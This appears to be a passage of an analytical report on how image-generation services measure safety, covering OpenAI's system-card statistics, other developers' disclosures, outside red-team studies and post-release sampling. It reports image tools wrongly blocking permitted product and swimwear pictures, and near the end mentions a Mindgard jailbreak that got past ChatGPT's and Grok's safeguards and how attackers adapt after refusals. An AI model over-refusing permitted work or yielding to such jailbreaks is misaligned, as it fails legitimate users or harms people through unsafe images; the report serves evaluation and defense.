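For sexual content, the old model failed on 4 prompts and Sunburst on 1. If those were five different prompts, b is 4 and c is 1. Five tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly with probability 12/32, so p is 0.375, above the usual limit of 0.05. The failure rate fell by three-quarters, but the result is quite compatible with no change. Even if the new model does better on every prompt where the two models' results differ, there must be at least six such prompts for the difference to be significant.

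According to OpenAI, no difference in unsafe images shown was statistically significant, in any category or overall. The card therefore doesn't demonstrate that Images 2.5 shows fewer unsafe images than its predecessor. OpenAI notes that the small increases, such as the one for wrongdoing, aren't significant either, but this gives little reassurance when a category has 245 prompts. A team would need roughly 2,300 prompts in a category to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of unsafe images from 2% to 1%.

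Two other differences did reach the limit: both versions made safe images more often than Images 2.0 did, overall and in the hate category. But OpenAI did not adjust for the number of comparisons, and about three of the 60 would reach the limit by chance even if nothing had changed.

Because the difference between Images 2.0's 51 failures and Sunburst's 34 was not statistically significant, the two models must have failed mostly on different prompts. At least 25 or so of Sunburst's failures must have come from prompts that Images 2.0 handled safely. A team that fixed only the prompts Images 2.0 had failed on would therefore have prevented few of Sunburst's failures.

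The re-run of Images 2.0 also suggests that rates from different system cards may not be comparable. In April, OpenAI reported 27 unsafe images that its system would have shown in instant mode, or 0.87%. In September, it reported 1.64% for the same model, apparently with the same number of prompts. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, and OpenAI may have changed the grader, the prompts or the safeguards in the meantime. A reader who compared the old model's 0.87% in the first card with the new model's 1.09% in the second would conclude that the new model was worse, but within the second card the new model had the lower rate, 1.09% against 1.64%.

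### What the newer cards leave out

The 2025 card reported how often the system refused permitted requests, but the cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 do not, and neither gives precision by category. All the test prompts were meant to produce violations, so the published table does not show whether OpenAI reduced failures from 1.64% to 1.09% by making the checks more accurate or by making them stricter.

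Wrongful refusals may be common. They reached 20.5% in one category in 2025, although the system has changed a great deal since. In a thread titled *Nano Banana Pro* on Google's developer forum, someone who works in the lingerie and sleepwear industry complains that a rival model repeatedly blocks ordinary product pictures. A test of a few thousand permitted swimwear, medical and news prompts would show how common such blocks are.

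The Images 2.5 card also drops the breakdown by layer, so readers can't repeat the overlap calculation. It doesn't separate new pictures from edits of uploaded photographs, where a real person is most likely to be harmed. The "other" category makes up nearly 30% of the prompts and combines compromising depictions of real people with religious satire.

### What other developers publish

Amazon Web Services (AWS) is the only other developer here with figures for both kinds of error. In July 2025, AWS reported that its generator Nova Canvas blocked 98.8% of about 3,000 harmful prompts and passed 98.1% of harmless ones. The harmless prompts were single words and short phrases, many taken from captions of ordinary photographs. Blocking about one in 53 of these is a rather high rate, and the test doesn't include harder cases, such as a wound-care diagram.

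AWS also reports blocking 98.1% of toxic content in a set sorted into subcategories such as gore and self-harm, but it published only the overall rate. Its page *Nova Canvas* lists September 30, 2026 as the model's end-of-life date, so these figures, like those for Sora 2, are probably for a product that is no longer available.

Microsoft's safety testing sounds thorough, but Microsoft published no figures from it. The *MAI-Image-2 Model Card* (2026) describes several rounds in which a red team attacked the model across eight categories of harm and the developers fixed what it found. It reports that the number of findings "decreased significantly" and that most of those remaining took moderate to high effort to reproduce. The *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) describes the later model's safety as "broadly consistent" with the previous version, which is hard to interpret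 without figures for that version.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) follow the same pattern. They list the harms Google tries to prevent and the kinds of testing it did. Both report human ratings of image quality, with margins of error of a few points, but not the rate at which violating images get through. On its *Trust & Safety* page, xAI promises detailed model cards for each frontier model, but it does not seem to have published one with safety figures for Grok's image generator.

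### What outside testers have found

Independent tests fill some of the gap. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *UniSAFE*, tested 15 models that handle both text and images. They wrote 781 descriptions of harmful pictures and turned each into several kinds of request, so that the intended result stayed the same while the route to it changed. The table shows how often the result was harmful for two commercial systems and one open model, OmniGen2:

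| Kind of request | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 | OmniGen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture from a written prompt | 26.4% | 44.0% | 55.8% |
| Edit of one picture | 29.0% | 51.6% | 44.9% |
| Combination of several pictures | 34.8% | 43.5% | 26.1% |
| Several rounds of editing | 31.3% | 53.9% | 17.4% |

Both commercial systems did worse when they edited a picture than when they started from a written prompt, which is a good reason to report edits separately. GPT-5 did worst when combining individually harmless pictures.

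OmniGen2's 17.4% for repeated editing is lower than GPT-5's 31.3%, probably in part because OmniGen2, like the video generator Gen-3 Turbo, sometimes fails to follow instructions. The researchers also rated each result 0 for a refusal, 1 for a harmless picture, and 2 or 3 for a harmful one. GPT-5's average of 0.97 is possible only if it refused at least a third of the requests. OmniGen2's average of 1.29 is what a model that never refuses would get if most of its harmful pictures were rated 3.

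These rates are far higher than the 1% or 2% that OpenAI reports, but the tests differ too much for direct comparison. Lee and colleagues used their own definition of harm instead of OpenAI's policy, designed their requests to avoid sounding dangerous, and tested an earlier system. Their grading is fairly trustworthy, because the average rating from three AI graders had a correlation of 0.96 with people's ratings. Two of those graders came from the same families as the commercial systems under test.

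Tests of open models mostly measure the generator without a service's safeguards. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports people's judgements of 1,500 images from five such models. Prompts for gore produced harmful images 89.2% of the time, compared with 47.6% for sexual content and 34.5% for self-harm. A company that builds on an open model can use such rates to estimate how much its own checks must catch in each category.

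Testers can also find harmful outputs that the developer has no rule against. In December 2025, Chomnalez and Rubinson reported in *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader* that Google's Nano Banana Pro produced images supporting all 30 false claims they tried, about politicians, public health and brands, so the true rate for similar claims is probably at least 88%. The harms listed in Google's model card for Nano Banana Pro, also called Gemini 3 Pro Image, include medical misinformation but no other kind of misinformation. Many of the images may therefore have passed the checks because the checks weren't set up to block them.

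The same applies to elections, where OpenAI reports a failure rate below 1% on its own political prompts. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) repeated a test from the spring on six image generators and found real safety improvements at only one company. Their test is closer to what a voter would worry about than OpenAI's, which measures how well the system follows OpenAI's policy.

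Some failures appear only when testers use the product as a customer would. In January 2026, Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that Grok's website did not check users' ages and that its app relied on the age users gave. A service can have well-chosen, stricter thresholds for teenagers but rarely apply them because it doesn't know which users are teenagers.

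### Measuring after release

To find out how many violating images ordinary users see, the service has to review a random sample of what it has shown. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an outside group, did this for Grok's public posts, but only the service can sample private images.

Suppose a service has shown one million images. Reviewers check 5,000 of them, chosen at random, and find 3 violations. Each reviewed image represents 200, so the best estimate is that the output check missed 600 violations. This estimate is rough because it depends on only three cases. The 95% interval for a count of 3 is about 0.62 to 8.8, which multiplied by 200 gives a range of roughly 120 to 1,750.

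To estimate recall, the team also needs to know how many violations the check caught. Suppose it blocked 10,000 other images in the same period, and reviewers find that 240 of a random 1,000 of these really were violating. That suggests 2,400 correct blocks in all:

recall = 2,400 / (2,400 + 600) = 80%

Recall could be anywhere from 58% to 95%, counting only the uncertainty in the number of missed images. The other measures are much more certain. Precision is about 24%, and the check wrongly blocked about 7,600 of roughly one million benign images, a false-positive rate of about 0.75%.

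Reviewing more blocked images would hardly improve the recall estimate, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the three missed violations. If the reviewers checked 20,000 shown images and found 12 violations, the range for recall would narrow to 70–89%.

The team can estimate missed violations more accurately with the same number of reviews by sampling more heavily from images that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 20,000 of the million shown images fall in that band and contain 500 of the 600 missed violations. If reviewers check 2,500 images from the band and 2,500 from the rest, the typical error in the estimate is about 210 images, compared with about 350 for a random sample of the same size. The team then has to weight each group's violation rate by the number of shown images in that group. It still has to sample the low-scoring images, because violations that the classifier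 scored as clearly harmless appear only there.

When violations are this rare, reviewers' mistakes can outnumber them. If a reviewer wrongly marks one benign image in 1,000 as violating, 5,000 images will produce about five false violations, more than the three in the example. A second person should therefore confirm every violation found. Three cases are also far too few to estimate a rate for each of nine categories. A team that wants those rates needs larger samples, or separate ones for the most serious harms.

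Sampling covers only images that exist, so it misses refused prompts. For most categories, the team can treat these prompts like generations that an early check stopped, by generating images for a sample of them without showing users and counting how many the policy permits.

AWS states that its abuse detection for Nova Canvas is fully automated, that no human reviews prompts or images, and that its platform does not store them. This protects customers' privacy but leaves each customer to sample its own images for violations. OpenAI monitors its image tools after release and reports that it has expanded this monitoring, but neither of its 2026 cards with test results gives a rate of violations among images shown to ordinary users.

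### When people adapt to the checks

The prompt that the security company Mindgard used to get past ChatGPT's safeguards in 2026 also worked on Grok, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). A system can have a safe-output score of 99% and still fail in this way, because the score is an average over prompts written before the test, while an attacker changes the request after each refusal and stops at the first one that works.

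The average also gives every prompt the same weight, although people misusing the service use some prompts much more than others. If only one of 3,112 test prompts reliably produces a violating image, the failure rate is 0.03%. But if someone posts that prompt on a popular forum and 10,000 people use it, the service produces 10,000 violating images.

A fixed test set also becomes easier over time. Developers study the failures and train the checks on them, so scores improve even if a slightly different request would still get past the checks. Hiding some prompts from the developers slows this, but hidden prompts go out of date too.

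The fixed set is still the right tool for comparing two versions of a system, because both get the same prompts. To measure how well a system resists people who adapt, a team needs new testers who can respond to what the system does, with a set amount of time for each category. Microsoft's remark that the remaining failures took "moderate to high" effort suggests that effort is the right thing to measure. A developer could report how many hours skilled testers needed to get the first violating image in each category, how many testers never got one, and how long the company took to fix the failures they found.
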